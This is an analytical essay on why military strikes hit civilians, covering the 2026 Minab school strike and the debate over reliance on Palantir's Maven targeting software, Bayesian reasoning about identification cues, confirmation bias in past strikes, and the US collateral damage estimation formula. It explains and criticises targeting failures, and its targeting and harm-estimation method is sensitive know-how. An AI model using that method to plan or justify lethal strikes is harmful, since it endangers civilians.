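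Vetting might still have caught the mistake. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it for the first day of a new campaign, according to The Decoder. CENTCOM reviewed its targets beforehand, but it is unclear whether anyone started the optional vetting process. The command's civilian-harm staff, by then down to one person, did not look at the site before the launch. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on AI, said there was no excuse for failing to verify the intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counter-terrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts.

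The strikes came at about 10:45 a.m. on Saturday 28 February, at the start of the Iranian working week. Satellite images show at least six precise hits inside the naval compound and a seventh on the school, according to Newswav. Accounts of how many missiles hit the school range from at least one, in a reconstruction by the Associated Press (2026), to three, in a legal analysis by Just Security. The weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile, which no other country in the conflict is known to operate. The pattern of hits suggests that the missiles flew accurately to the points planners had chosen, but the record behind those coordinates was wrong.

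Death tolls vary with the source:

| Source | Reported deaths |
|---|---|
| Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties | At least 157, most of them children; at least 95 people wounded |
| Torpey | More than 150, including at least 123 children |
| Iranian authorities, cited by Human Rights Watch | At least 175 |
| Iranian state media, cited by The New Arab | 168 children and 14 teachers, or 182 in all |

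Outsiders have had little chance to check these figures on the ground. Nine days after the attack, AFP reported in *What we know about alleged strike on Iran school* (2026) that it could not reach the site to verify the toll. Human Rights Watch did match some names on lists of the dead with details on body bags and coffins.

### The investigations

An official told the Associated Press that American officers had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. President Trump nonetheless blamed Iran at first. On 11 March the New York Times (2026) reported a military investigation's preliminary finding that the United States was responsible and that CENTCOM officers had created the target coordinates from outdated DIA data.

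American forces assess a strike in three stages. The first two establish, among other things, whether the weapon hit the intended target and what it damaged. After this strike, analysts finished both within a week. In the third stage, analysts, typically from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence to work out what happened and how it affected the wider mission. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that nobody had ordered this stage by early July. Cohen's sources called the omission unprecedented for a strike of this importance. A US official disagreed, saying that an independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time. One of the sources said they could have.

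The dispute matters beyond the question of blame because other old records on the target lists might have had the same fault. If they did, the people using those lists needed to know quickly. Investigators had interviewed the people involved in the strike, but CENTCOM restricted what the investigators learned to a handful of officers while American forces were still bombing Iran.

The independent investigator submitted a report in April, and CENTCOM kept it. The official who spoke to Cohen attributed the delay to the need to examine failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. In July, lawmakers publicly demanded the findings, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the report would stay closed until after the 3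 November elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). As of early December, the Pentagon appears not to have published the report.

In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. In the mission's view, American forces had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and the failure "went beyond mere negligence" because they were aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly, Torpey reports. CNN's account of the bypassed alerts, if it is correct, would support that finding, since it is hard to claim ignorance of a risk after overriding a warning about it. But it would not settle how specific the warning was. An officer who saw "this record is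 old" on hundreds of entries would have known that some of them were probably wrong, but not that this one was a school. The Defense Department declined to comment on the UN report.

### Accounts of the software's part

The American force struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software platform for combining intelligence and recommending targets. Accounts differ on whether Maven contributed to the bombing of the school.

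In March, officials described a mistake made by people using old data. Sources told the Washington Post (2026), which was also asking about the role of AI, that an intelligence error on the target list probably caused the strike. By this account, the error was in the DIA's records before any software processed them.

In Bloomberg's September investigation, officials familiar with the unpublished Pentagon review said some CENTCOM personnel had relied too heavily on Maven, Torpey reports. Staff entered the Minab site, still catalogued as an IRGC facility, into the system with other candidates, and the system returned it as a recommended target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it is unclear why. Work on target lists that had once taken hours now took minutes. The officials also named bad intelligence and outdated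 imagery as causes.

According to Torpey, a Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that nothing points to a failure of the company's software, and that Palantir answers neither for the data in the system nor for catching flawed intelligence. Two sources who know the company's contracts agreed that the quality of what goes into Maven is mainly the government's responsibility. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials similarly say that the systems largely did what their makers had programmed them to do, and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

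These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Everyone agrees that the false record existed before Maven processed it, and a staff working with paper lists could have bombed the same building. Palantir's defence is also compatible with Bloomberg's finding, because a program can work as designed while its users wrongly believe it checks for stale data. Each side would then assume the other was doing the check, and it would not get done. Whoever trained those users and whoever wrote the contract would share responsibility for the missing check.

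The alerts that CNN described make the reliance on Maven harder to explain. If the databases marked the records as out of date, staff did not need Maven to discover it. Perhaps the alerts reached the senior officers who approved the list but did not appear in what Maven's users saw, which would be a fault in how the systems were connected. Or perhaps the same people saw both the alerts and Maven's recommendation and trusted the recommendation more, which would be a fault of judgement under pressure. The Pentagon's report may contain the answer.

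Since the strike, Palantir has added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that a human reviewer may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. Targeting specialists have also suggested a simpler check that would automatically compare every target with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person for review. This check would very likely have flagged the Minab school, but it would be less likely to catch an unmapped clinic or families sheltering in an empty barracks. Someone would also still have to act on the flags. CNN reported that the records for Iran already carried warnings, and that senior officers approved the targets because checking them would have taken too long.

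## Identifying people and vehicles while events unfold

The planners of the Minab strike had years to discover that their file was out of date. A drone crew that comes across a lorry at night may have no file on it and has to judge who is inside mainly from what the lorry does.

American rules of engagement in both Afghanistan and Iraq required reasonable certainty for positive identification (PID). A crew can sometimes meet this standard by recognising the enemy's uniforms, flags or equipment. Against fighters who dress like everyone else, it usually has to rely on conduct. Someone who fires at the force has committed a hostile act, while someone who seems about to fire has shown hostile intent, and troops may then shoot first in self-defence.

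The 2005 US standing rules of engagement defined hostile intent as the threat of imminent use of force, but said that imminent does "not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". According to *Tackling Tough Calls* (2016), by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, this wording defines imminent only by what it does not mean and sets no limit on how far ahead the threat may lie. Several veterans told the clinic's researchers that they had received little or no training in judging intent. By the clinic's count, international and Afghan government forces killed 2,050 Afghan civilians between 2008 and 2013 at checkpoints and convoys, in searches and in air strikes. Troops often have to judge hostile intent in such operations, but no public record shows how many of these deaths resulted from a wrong judgement.

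### The cues at Uruzgan

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, an American special forces team was searching a village in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, for a Taliban explosives factory. An AC-130 gunship spotted three vehicles heading towards the village. Intercepted radio messages suggested that Taliban fighters were gathering to attack, although nothing tied those messages to the vehicles. A Predator drone crew in Nevada followed the vehicles for nearly four hours before helicopters destroyed all three. The passengers were civilians. Village elders counted 23 dead, while American investigators counted 15 or 16.

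The military later released a transcript of the drone crew's conversations with one another and with the controller on the ground. *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021) uses it to trace how they built the case for a strike. They looked for weapons, military-aged males and "tactical manoeuvring". They also used "PID" (positive identification) to mean spotting a weapon, as in "we cannot PID weapons at this time". Major General Timothy McHale, who led the main investigation, criticised this usage. A rifle is only one piece of evidence about the person carrying it, and plenty of Afghan villagers owned one. Being a military-aged male is even weaker evidence, since the term covers most of the men in any village.

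The controller treated positive identification (PID) as the final requirement before an attack. He told the gunship's crew, "We really need PID to start dropping", according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*.

At about 6:20 a.m. the vehicles turned away from the American team. The drone crew first thought they were just following the road. Later the crew and the controller wondered whether the vehicles were circling round to attack from the side or trying to get away. Holder points out that both explanations assume that the passengers were fighters. The loose definition of "imminent" made it very hard to disprove that the vehicles were planning an attack, because a convoy that has driven away for more than two hours can always turn back.

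### What aerial video shows and hides

A crew can use drone video to count vehicles, see where they stop and follow a man from one house to the next, but the video is much worse at showing who the man is. An infrared camera works at night because it records heat, but it doesn't show colour, including the red of a hospital's emblem. Drone video usually has no sound. Roofs and trees hide people, and when the operator zooms in on one person, the crew can no longer see anyone outside the frame.

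On 16 July 2014, Israeli forces watched several figures run into a compound at Gaza's harbour that they believed Hamas used. They fired two missiles and killed four boys aged ten and eleven. A naval intelligence officer later said that a child and a man run differently, and that he had felt these were adults. Israel's attorney general accepted that people on the ground could easily see they were children, but judged the attack by what the aerial picture showed. The state's lawyers argued that the forces could not have identified them as children from the air. If so, the video could not have shown that they were adults either, and the officer's feeling must have come largely from what he expected to find there.

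Objects are also hard to identify. In Gaza in January 2009, by the Israeli military's account, a commander mistook firewood that men were carrying for rocket launchers because the drone image was grainy. The shelling that followed killed 21 members of one family. Israeli soldiers had told the family the day before to gather in the house that was shelled, so the army already had information that might have corrected the mistake. American records contain similar errors. WNYC's *Military Documents Show U.S. Airstrikes Have Led to Thousands of Civilian Deaths* quotes examples from the journalist Azmat Khan, including an elderly woman identified as an "adult male" and a child identified as a "heavy object" being dragged into a building.

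Some experiments suggest that live video also makes people use other information less well. McGuirl, Sarter and Woods gave participants in a simulated emergency a continuous aerial video feed alongside spoken and written reports. The participants trusted the video more than the reports and did little to check one against the other. Nearly all of them missed important changes that the video did not show. Oron-Gilad and Parmet found that video from an unmanned ground vehicle made people on a patrol exercise slower to get their bearings and respond to threats. Neither experiment involved choosing a target, and the second used a ground-level camera, so they support only the modest conclusion that a commander watching a screen should probably have someone else read the messages.

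### How much a cue is worth

A cue from any sensor is informative only to the extent that it is more common among hostile vehicles than among innocent ones. How much it should change a crew's judgement also depends on the base rate, which is the proportion of real targets among everything the crew is looking at.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 vehicle in 100 on a certain road is hostile, and that a cue such as driving in close formation without lights appears in 90 per cent of hostile vehicles and 10 per cent of innocent ones. A vehicle showing the cue is about 8 per cent likely to be hostile, not 90 per cent, because innocent vehicles are so numerous that even a tenth of them far outnumber the hostile ones. The table shows how many of 10,000 vehicles remain as the crew keeps only those with one, two and then three equally reliable cues.

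| Cues seen | Hostile vehicles left | Innocent vehicles left | Chance that a vehicle is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| One | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| Two | 81 | 99 | 45% |
| Three | 73 | 10 | 88% |

This is Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Its quickest form uses odds:

new odds = old odds × (how often hostile vehicles show the cue ÷ how often innocent vehicles show it)

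Here the ratio is 90 ÷ 10, or 9. The odds start at 1 to 99, and each cue multiplies them by 9.

The table holds only if the cues are independent, meaning that an innocent vehicle showing the first cue is no more likely than any other innocent vehicle to show the second. If the first cue instead made an analyst suspicious enough to describe almost any driving as evasive and almost any bag as heavy, hostile and innocent vehicles would receive the later labels equally often. The ratio for each of those labels would be 1, and the chance that the vehicle is hostile would stay near 8 per cent however many were added. If the cues are partly dependent, so that innocent vehicles that have aroused suspicion get each further label 60 per cent of the time, against 90 per cent for hostile ones, three cues raise the chance to only 17 per cent.

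Cues can also depend on one another even when the observer is unbiased. The passengers at Uruzgan were Hazaras, an ethnic group that the Taliban had persecuted. They were crossing Taliban territory and travelled close together and at night because they thought it safer, so these two cues had a single innocent cause. When the passengers stopped to pray, the pilot took it as confirmation that they were Taliban, but this cue had almost no value because praying at dawn is about as common among other Afghan travellers.

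In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading an American Ranger platoon in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement and his machine-gunners confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded. If the snipers and gunners had heard about the intercepts and were watching the same slope, they were interpreting the same ambiguous movement while expecting to see the enemy, so their reports did not independently confirm the intercepts.

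The same rule applies when a search finds nothing. The Uruzgan crew had trouble seeing weapons, which the pilot explained by saying that the men were hiding them under their clothes. Suppose, for simplicity, that every hostile group is armed and every innocent one is unarmed, and that a good camera reveals a weapon in 60 per cent of armed groups and seems to reveal one in 5 per cent of unarmed groups. If the chance of hostility starts at 8 per cent, a sighting raises it to just over 50 per cent, and finding nothing must lower it to just under 4 per cent. A crew that becomes more suspicious whether or not it sees a weapon is no longer using the search as evidence.

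An experienced officer could fairly object that nobody knows the base rate on a given road, and that 1 in 100 is much too low near a village where fighters are gathering. If it is 1 in 10, one cue raises the probability to 50 per cent and two raise it to 90. Two competent people can therefore watch the same video and reach different conclusions. It helps them to know whether they disagree about the video or about how many fighters are in the area, since different evidence would settle each question.

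### Deciding by recognition

Aircrew rarely do this arithmetic in the cockpit. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein studied experienced fire commanders and found that they seldom compared courses of action. In about four-fifths of the decisions he examined, the commander recognised the situation as a familiar kind. Klein built his recognition-primed decision model on this finding. In this model, an experienced person who recognises a situation knows which goals are realistic, which cues matter, what should happen next and what action usually works. They imagine carrying out that action, adjust it if something would go wrong, and act on the first version that seems good enough.

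This way of deciding has a built-in check, because the decision-maker expects certain things to happen next. If a fire does not respond to water as a kitchen fire should, a good commander suspects that it is not a kitchen fire and pulls the crew out. The check fails if people explain the surprise away.

Klein long disagreed about intuition with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist best known for studying its errors. They eventually agreed that people should trust intuition only when the environment is regular enough for cues to predict outcomes and they have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. A patrol that has walked through the same market for months may sense an ambush because the children have gone, and that feeling is worth taking seriously.

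Drone crews often learn less from experience than their hours of viewing suggest. They may have watched thousands of hours of video, but after a strike they see wreckage and may never learn who was in the vehicle. Records of who was killed can also mislead them. Holder cites an intelligence source who told The Intercept that men killed in strikes were counted as enemies unless evidence showed otherwise. Learning from such records will make a crew more confident without improving its accuracy.

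### Expectation on the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its officers had heard that Iran had moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both civilian and military aircraft. A year earlier an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the Stark, and killed 37 sailors, and the navy had faulted the Stark's captain for failing to defend his ship. When an aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas and flew towards the Vincennes, the crew had good reason to fear an attack.

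A sailor then reported a transponder code that suggested a military aircraft. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official investigation, concluded that the signal probably came from another aircraft at the airport, because the sailor had left his equipment pointed there. From then on, several of the crew were sure they were facing an F-14. The ship's computerised combat system, Aegis, correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian code. But men in the control room told the captain that it was descending and speeding up, as an attacking fighter would.

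Fogarty's team called this "scenario fulfillment", meaning that a crew member under stress had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected. The display made this easier because the large screens did not show altitude, so the crew had to read it off a small panel and work out whether the aircraft was climbing. One officer called out that the aircraft might be an airliner. The captain, who had less than four minutes to decide, acknowledged him and fired.

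In terms of Klein's model, the crew recognised a familiar pattern, but the altitude readings should have shown them it was the wrong one. The accident involved distrust of a machine that was correct, whereas later discussion of military software has focused more on people who trust machines too much.

### Confirmation bias at Uruzgan and Kabul

Having more time than the Vincennes crew's few minutes does not prevent this kind of error. At Uruzgan, image analysts in Florida watched the same video as the drone crew and sent their assessments by text. At 5:37 a.m. they reported at least one child near a vehicle. The sensor operator swore and demanded a still image, and the pilot complained that the analysts were quicker to report children than rifles. Two hours later the pilot passed the report to the ground controller as "two possible children". The controller asked whether this meant teenagers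 or toddlers. The crew settled on adolescents of about twelve, and the analysts agreed. The controller replied that a twelve- or thirteen-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. This exchange took about two minutes, during which nothing in the video changed.

In contrast, the crew readily accepted sightings of weapons. Over the morning they reported three rifles, and the Florida analysts supported them, but there were no weapons in the vehicles. Long observation alone can produce such errors. If each careful look at an unarmed group has a 5 per cent chance of producing a false sighting of a rifle, twenty separate looks have a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one. Even if a crew never failed to spot a weapon in an armed group, at least one sighting in twenty looks would be only about 1.6 times as likely with an armed group as with an unarmed one. A log that records apparent sightings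 but not the looks that found nothing will make this evidence seem far stronger than it is.

McHale blamed the crew heavily for having "ignored or downplayed" signs that the convoy was not an attacking force and for "inaccurate and unprofessional" reporting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) also blames higher command posts, which should have analysed the crew's reports and given the ground commander an independent view. General Stanley McChrystal, the American commander in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers and admonished two more.

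Holder thinks these findings overlook how the crew's job was defined. The controller had called the vehicles "bad" at the outset and had said that the team would have to work on getting "enough to engage". On this reading, the crew's job was to find evidence for a strike, and nobody had the job of finding out who the passengers were. Holder accepts that one transcript cannot show how common this is, but it suggests that giving somebody the job of identifying the passengers would have helped more than advice to keep an open mind.

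The strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 followed a similar course, although the Americans had far more cameras. Three days earlier, a bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of the Islamic State group, had killed 13 American service members and more than 100 civilians at the airport. General Kenneth McKenzie said in a briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021) that American commanders received more than 60 reports of further threats in the 36 hours before the strike, some of them contradictory. Many mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. On the day of the strike, the Americans were using up to six drones to watch a compound they believed ISIS-K was using. A white Corolla arrived there at 8:52 a.m. They followed it for eight hours and then destroyed it with a missile. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The strike killed him and nine other civilians, including seven children.

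The Corolla was a common car on Afghan roads (The Intercept, 2021). Suppose, with invented numbers, that Kabul had 5,000 white Corollas and exactly one carried a bomb. If the bomber's car had a 50 per cent chance of stopping at the compound that day, and each of the others had a 1 in 1,000 chance, then about five innocent Corollas would be expected to stop there, compared with an average of 0.5 for the bomber's. A white Corolla that stopped at the compound would therefore have about a 9 per cent chance of being the bomber's, which is easily enough to justify following it but far too low to justify attacking it.

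The later cues added much less than they appeared to. Ahmadi collected a bag, which analysts noticed because the airport bomber had used a computer bag. The several men he picked up and dropped off were colleagues. Others helped him load containers of water, which the team took for explosives. Analysts called his route erratic and thought he was avoiding cameras. *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, found the initial interest in the car reasonable but concluded that confirmation bias then shaped how analysts read its movements. He thought the mistake was probably in linking sound intelligence to that particular house and car. In September, McKenzie had still insisted that the compound was definitely associated with ISIS-K, and said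 that rockets had been fired from it the day after the strike. Both men could be partly right, because uninvolved people may visit a place that attackers use.

McKenzie said that the strike was not rushed, but also that the team had no time to establish a pattern of life, a picture of how someone moves built from repeated observation. The team watched Ahmadi for eight hours and could not tell from that what he did on other days. A week of watching might have revealed that he regularly drove colleagues around and took water home.

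After commanders had approved the strike, a new report indicated that the attackers would wait until the next day, but the team did not want to lose sight of the car and went ahead. Trees and an overhang hid part of the courtyard, and an analyst who saw movement near the house in the last moments had no time to react. When Said's investigators studied the final two minutes of video without time pressure, they could see a child. The team took the large fireball as proof that the car had held a bomb, but later analysis found that a propane tank behind the car was the most likely cause.

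### Fatigue and failed equipment at Kunduz

Early on 3 October 2015, an AC-130 gunship went to help American and Afghan forces who had been fighting in Kunduz for about five days and wanted it to attack a large building held by the Taliban. Equipment failures had left the crew unable to send video or receive electronic messages. The crew believed they were under threat, so they circled much further out than planned, which made their targeting system less accurate. When they entered the building's coordinates, the sensor pointed at an empty field.

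The crew looked for a large building nearby and found one about 300 metres away, a hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières. The navigator questioned the distance from the coordinates. A sensor operator said he could see no hostile act or hostile intent there. He entered the coordinates again, and this time the sensor found the correct building, which he thought looked like a county prison.

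The crew now had two candidates and asked the ground force for a description of the target. The ground force described an outer wall, several buildings inside it and an arch-shaped gate. The hospital had a gate with a covered overhang, and after some discussion the crew agreed that this was the arch. Their attack on the hospital killed 42 people. Walls and gates are common in large compounds, so the description did little to separate the hospital from the real target. The second set of sensor readings was much better evidence, but the crew's distrust of it is understandable because the same system had just shown them a field.

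The American investigation blamed human error and twelve technical failures, and General John Campbell, who then commanded American forces in Afghanistan, said that fatigue and a high tempo of operations had contributed. Nobody can isolate the effect of fatigue on a single decision, but laboratory research on sleep loss suggests that tired people can often manage familiar tasks but are worse at revising a plan when something unexpected happens and at communicating with one another. The crew at Kunduz had to do both when they needed to drop a first guess and compare descriptions over the radio with people who could not see what the crew saw. A NATO inquiry could not determine whether the crew had the hospital's coordinates available.

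### An unheeded doubt at Deir ez-Zor

On 17 September 2016, American, Australian, British and Danish aircraft attacked what they took to be an Islamic State camp near the Syrian city of Deir ez-Zor. The men there were probably fighting for the Syrian government, whose forces the coalition did not intend to attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Mistaken Targeting, Communication Delays Caused Strike on Syrian Forces* traces the error to one vehicle. Two days before the strike, analysts following the vehicle had wrongly labelled it as Islamic State. It drove to the camp, where people treated it "with deference", and the analysts inferred that the whole camp was Islamic State.

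Soldiers in any army may show deference to a visiting officer, so the cue was some evidence of the passenger's importance but very weak evidence of which side he was on. The camp's identification then rested mostly on the label. If analysts had been 70 per cent sure of the vehicle, they should not have been much surer of the camp, but nobody seems to have accounted for this doubt when identifying the camp. Pellerin reports in *U.S. Air Forces Central Command Completes Dayr Az Zawr Investigation* that observers saw no recognisable uniforms or flags, so they could not use the men's clothing to correct the mistake.

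One analyst wrote in a chatroom that the camp could not be Islamic State because it had a tank. The group had captured tanks in Syria and Iraq, so a tank did not rule it out, but it was still a good reason to look again. The comment had no effect on the decision. Brigadier General Richard Coe, who investigated the strike, noted that no "red team" had been assigned to argue against the identification. U.S. Central Command's *U.S Air Forces Central Command completes Dayr Az Zawr investigation* (2016) reports that the early labelling influenced later analysis and that coalition staff missed opportunities to raise contrary evidence with decision-makers. The Washington Examiner's *Probe faults ‘confirmation bias’ for mistaken US and coalition bombing* quotes Coe's finding that planners had also failed to notice some of this evidence.

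The coalition had one more chance to find out when it took the unusual step of telling Russia, Syria's ally, where it would strike, but an officer gave the wrong location. Russian officials telephoned as soon as the bombing began and asked for their usual contact, who was unavailable. Another 27 minutes passed before they delivered the message and the coalition stopped. Investigators could confirm 15 deaths from overhead video, while the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights reported more than 80.

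The published findings do not show that nobody acted on the comment because of the analyst's rank. Even without being told to keep quiet, a junior person who sees several senior people accept an identification may assume they know more, and may mention a doubt once, politely, without pressing it. The communication channel also matters. In the Uruzgan strike, the analysts in Florida reached the ground controller only through the drone crew, who softened what they said. In Kabul, support teams could offer context to the people deciding on the strike only by secure chat.

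After an American strike killed a woman and a child at El Buur, Somalia, in 2018, an investigator found that an analyst had felt pressure to work quickly. The recommendations, in The Intercept's *Attachment 3-2*, include telling analysts that accuracy matters more than speed, reporting any discrepancy however far the strike has progressed, and telling everyone in the operations centre that they may speak up at any point. Permission to speak up would probably not have been enough at Deir ez-Zor, where the analyst did voice doubt. A stronger rule would require someone to answer such doubts before the attack proceeds.

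### Hindsight

Readers of these cases already know the outcomes. In experiments in the 1970s, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who know an outcome judge it to have been more predictable than people who do not, and are largely unaware that the knowledge affects their judgement. The tank, the child and the climbing airliner stand out because the reader knows that they mattered, but for the people involved they were a few items among hundreds.

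A finding of confirmation bias can itself be a product of hindsight. If Ahmadi's car had contained a bomb, the analysts who connected the bag, the route and the containers would have been praised for their experience. Interpreting ambiguous evidence in the light of earlier intelligence is often correct, and the Bayesian calculation requires it. The error is counting the same suspicion several times. A bad outcome does not prove that analysts did this, so an investigator has to show it from the records.

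These five cases are also all failures. In most of them somebody voiced a doubt beforehand, but people may voice doubts just as often before strikes that hit the right target, and nobody publishes those transcripts. Without them, an outsider cannot say how much an analyst's objection should lower the estimated probability that the target has been correctly identified.

Said judged the Kabul strike by what the team knew at the time, which is the legal test. "It was not unreasonable; it just turned out to be incorrect", he said, as quoted in Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021). This test guards against hindsight, provided that investigators also ask, as the Nuremberg judges did in List's case, whether ignorance came from a failure to look. McHale's investigation criticised the crew for softening the reports of children but, as Holder notes, paid no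 serious attention to the controller's suggestion that the children might be combatants, and praised him as "the most mature voice on the radio".

A fairer test is what someone else concluded from much the same evidence at the time, without knowing the outcome. The frigate USS Sides was tracking the airliner too. Its captain also took it for an F-14, but he saw no threat in its course, detected no attack radar and held his fire. The comparison is imperfect because his ship was not fighting gunboats, but it shows that even an officer who had misidentified the aircraft could see reasons not to shoot.

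## Estimating civilian harm and weighing it against military advantage

Even when a crew identifies its target correctly, the weapon may kill people nearby. Staff predict that harm with tables and a formula, but the commander has no formula for weighing it against the expected military advantage.

### How staff estimate the harm

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) describes the American procedure in detail. A classified version has since replaced it, according to Defense Daily. The core of the method is probably still in use, since a course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) lists the casualty worksheets and tables of weapon effects.

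The method has five levels. At each one, an analyst draws a hazard area around the target and looks for civilians or protected objects inside it. The radius comes from a table and combines the reach of the weapon's effects with the likely errors in its guidance and in the target's coordinates. If the area is clear, the result is "low" and the analysis can normally stop. Otherwise, the analyst moves to the next level, which shrinks the area by restricting how the force may attack.

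For the warehouse from the earlier examples, the analyst begins level 1 by checking that someone has positively identified the target, that it is valid, and that hitting it would not release chemicals or cause a flood. The analyst also asks whether civilians use the building. The hazard area at this level is large enough for almost any conventional American weapon, so it includes the family's house across the yard. If the newest imagery is more than 90 days old, the analyst must tell the commander about the added risk.

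Level 2 allows only precision-guided weapons, and level 3 specifies the warhead and fuse. Through level 3, the radius is the distance at which an unprotected person in the open has less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound. At level 4, the bomb must normally explode underground or inside the target, so the ground or the target absorbs most of the fragments. The analyst assumes that the neighbours are indoors and checks that the blast would do almost no structural damage to their homes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff admit that nobody has characterised the effects of debris thrown by the blast, although they have seen it injure people in operations.

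Each way of reducing harm has a drawback. A bomb that explodes in the air spares buildings but is more dangerous to anyone outdoors. Most fragments fly forward, so the pilot can approach along a line that points away from the house, unless air defences make that line too dangerous. Planners can also move the aim point, but the strike may then leave the rockets intact.

If the house is still inside the hazard area, the analyst estimates casualties at level 5:

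casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The number of people comes from a table of typical densities for each kind of building by day, by night and during special events such as religious holidays. The casualty factor is 1 if the inner half of the hazard radius reaches the building and 0.25 if only the outer half does.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,200 square feet of the family's house lie in the outer half of the radius, and that the table gives four people per 1,000 square feet at night and two by day. The formula gives 1.2 casualties at night and 0.6 by day, which the analyst rounds up to 2 and 1. The analyst then compares these figures with the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, a limit set for the whole operation. If the limit is 1, the force may attack only by day. If both figures exceed the limit, the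 decision goes to the defense secretary or the president, unless they have delegated it.

Small choices can change the estimate a lot. If the planners move the aim point slightly, so that the inner half of the radius just touches the house, the casualty factor rises to 1 and the night estimate rises from 2 to 5. An analyst who has watched the house may replace the table's density with an observed one, but the new figure is valid only while the observation continues. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell analysts to record their assumptions and never to present the estimate as a precise casualty count.

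In dynamic targeting there may be no time for any of this. A controller on the ground or the aircrew may then make a "field" estimate, usually by voice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this a degraded form of the method with a higher risk.

### What the estimate leaves out

The method assumes that the weapon works as designed. It leaves out people whose presence nobody could predict, such as a passerby or a driver who turns into the street after the last check. It also leaves out secondary explosions, which happen when the bomb sets off munitions or fuel stored at the target. This omission is serious at the warehouse because, if the informant is right about the rockets, their explosion may be the greatest danger to the family.

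The estimate of civilian harm also depends on identifying the target correctly. Once a building is identified as a military target, the analyst counts only the civilians around it, unless it also has a civilian use. In the Kabul strike, the man in the car was a civilian, which no calculation of blast radius would have revealed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say in a footnote that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. A perfect estimate of harm to people nearby would therefore not have prevented most of them.

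On 17 March 2017, in the al-Jadida district of Mosul, two snipers on the second floor of a house were firing at Iraqi troops advancing against the Islamic State group (ISIS). The American-led coalition dropped one guided bomb on the house, with 192 pounds of explosive and a delayed fuse to confine the damage. Isler (2017) reported in *Executive Summary of the Investigation of the Alleged Civilian Casualty Incident* that the bomb alone should have damaged no more than 16 to 20 per cent of the building. But it set off explosives that ISIS had stored there, which had at least four times the bomb's charge. The building collapsed, killing 101 civilians who were sheltering out of sight on the lower floors. Four more died next door. Witnesses and journalists reported another 36 people who may have been inside, and Airwars records that the coalition conceded between 105 and 141 deaths.

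Far fewer people would probably have died if only one of the two hidden facts had been true. Without the stored explosives, most of the damage should have stayed upstairs, and if nobody had been sheltering below, the second explosion would have destroyed a house with only the snipers in it. A commander who treats the exclusions as separate small risks can miss how much worse they are together.

Isler, the American brigadier general who investigated the strike, concluded that the officer who approved it could not have predicted the civilians or the explosives in the house. Iraqi troops had watched the sector for three days and seen no civilians use the house. Isler's conclusion is reasonable for that house but less convincing for the district. Coalition surveillance had shown ISIS driving families from their homes and planting bombs in the area. Those families needed shelter, and many had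 accepted a neighbour's offer of it. A planner could have expected some houses to hold many more people than a density table for normal times would suggest, and some to hold explosives.

### Why one expected figure hides risk

Suppose two civilian cleaners work in a target building every night, and a night attack would certainly kill both. A second target is beside a house where a family of ten sleeps one night in five, and a night attack would kill everyone at home. Either attack would kill two civilians on average, but the useful precautions differ.

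The commander would learn nothing new about the cleaners by watching the first building longer. The commander has to attack at another hour, choose another weapon, or decide whether the target is worth two lives. At the second building, somebody should look at the house just before the attack. If the observer detects the family nine times in ten when they are at home, and the commander then holds fire, the average number of deaths falls from 2 to 0.2. The attack still goes ahead on about four nights in five.

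A cut-off of five deaths, applied to the average, would allow both attacks, although the second has a 20 per cent chance of killing twice that many people. The casualty factor also fails to show this difference. For a house with ten people in it, a factor of 0.25 gives an estimate of 2.5 casualties, which could mean that about a quarter of them will be hurt or that there is a one in four chance of the house collapsing on all of them.

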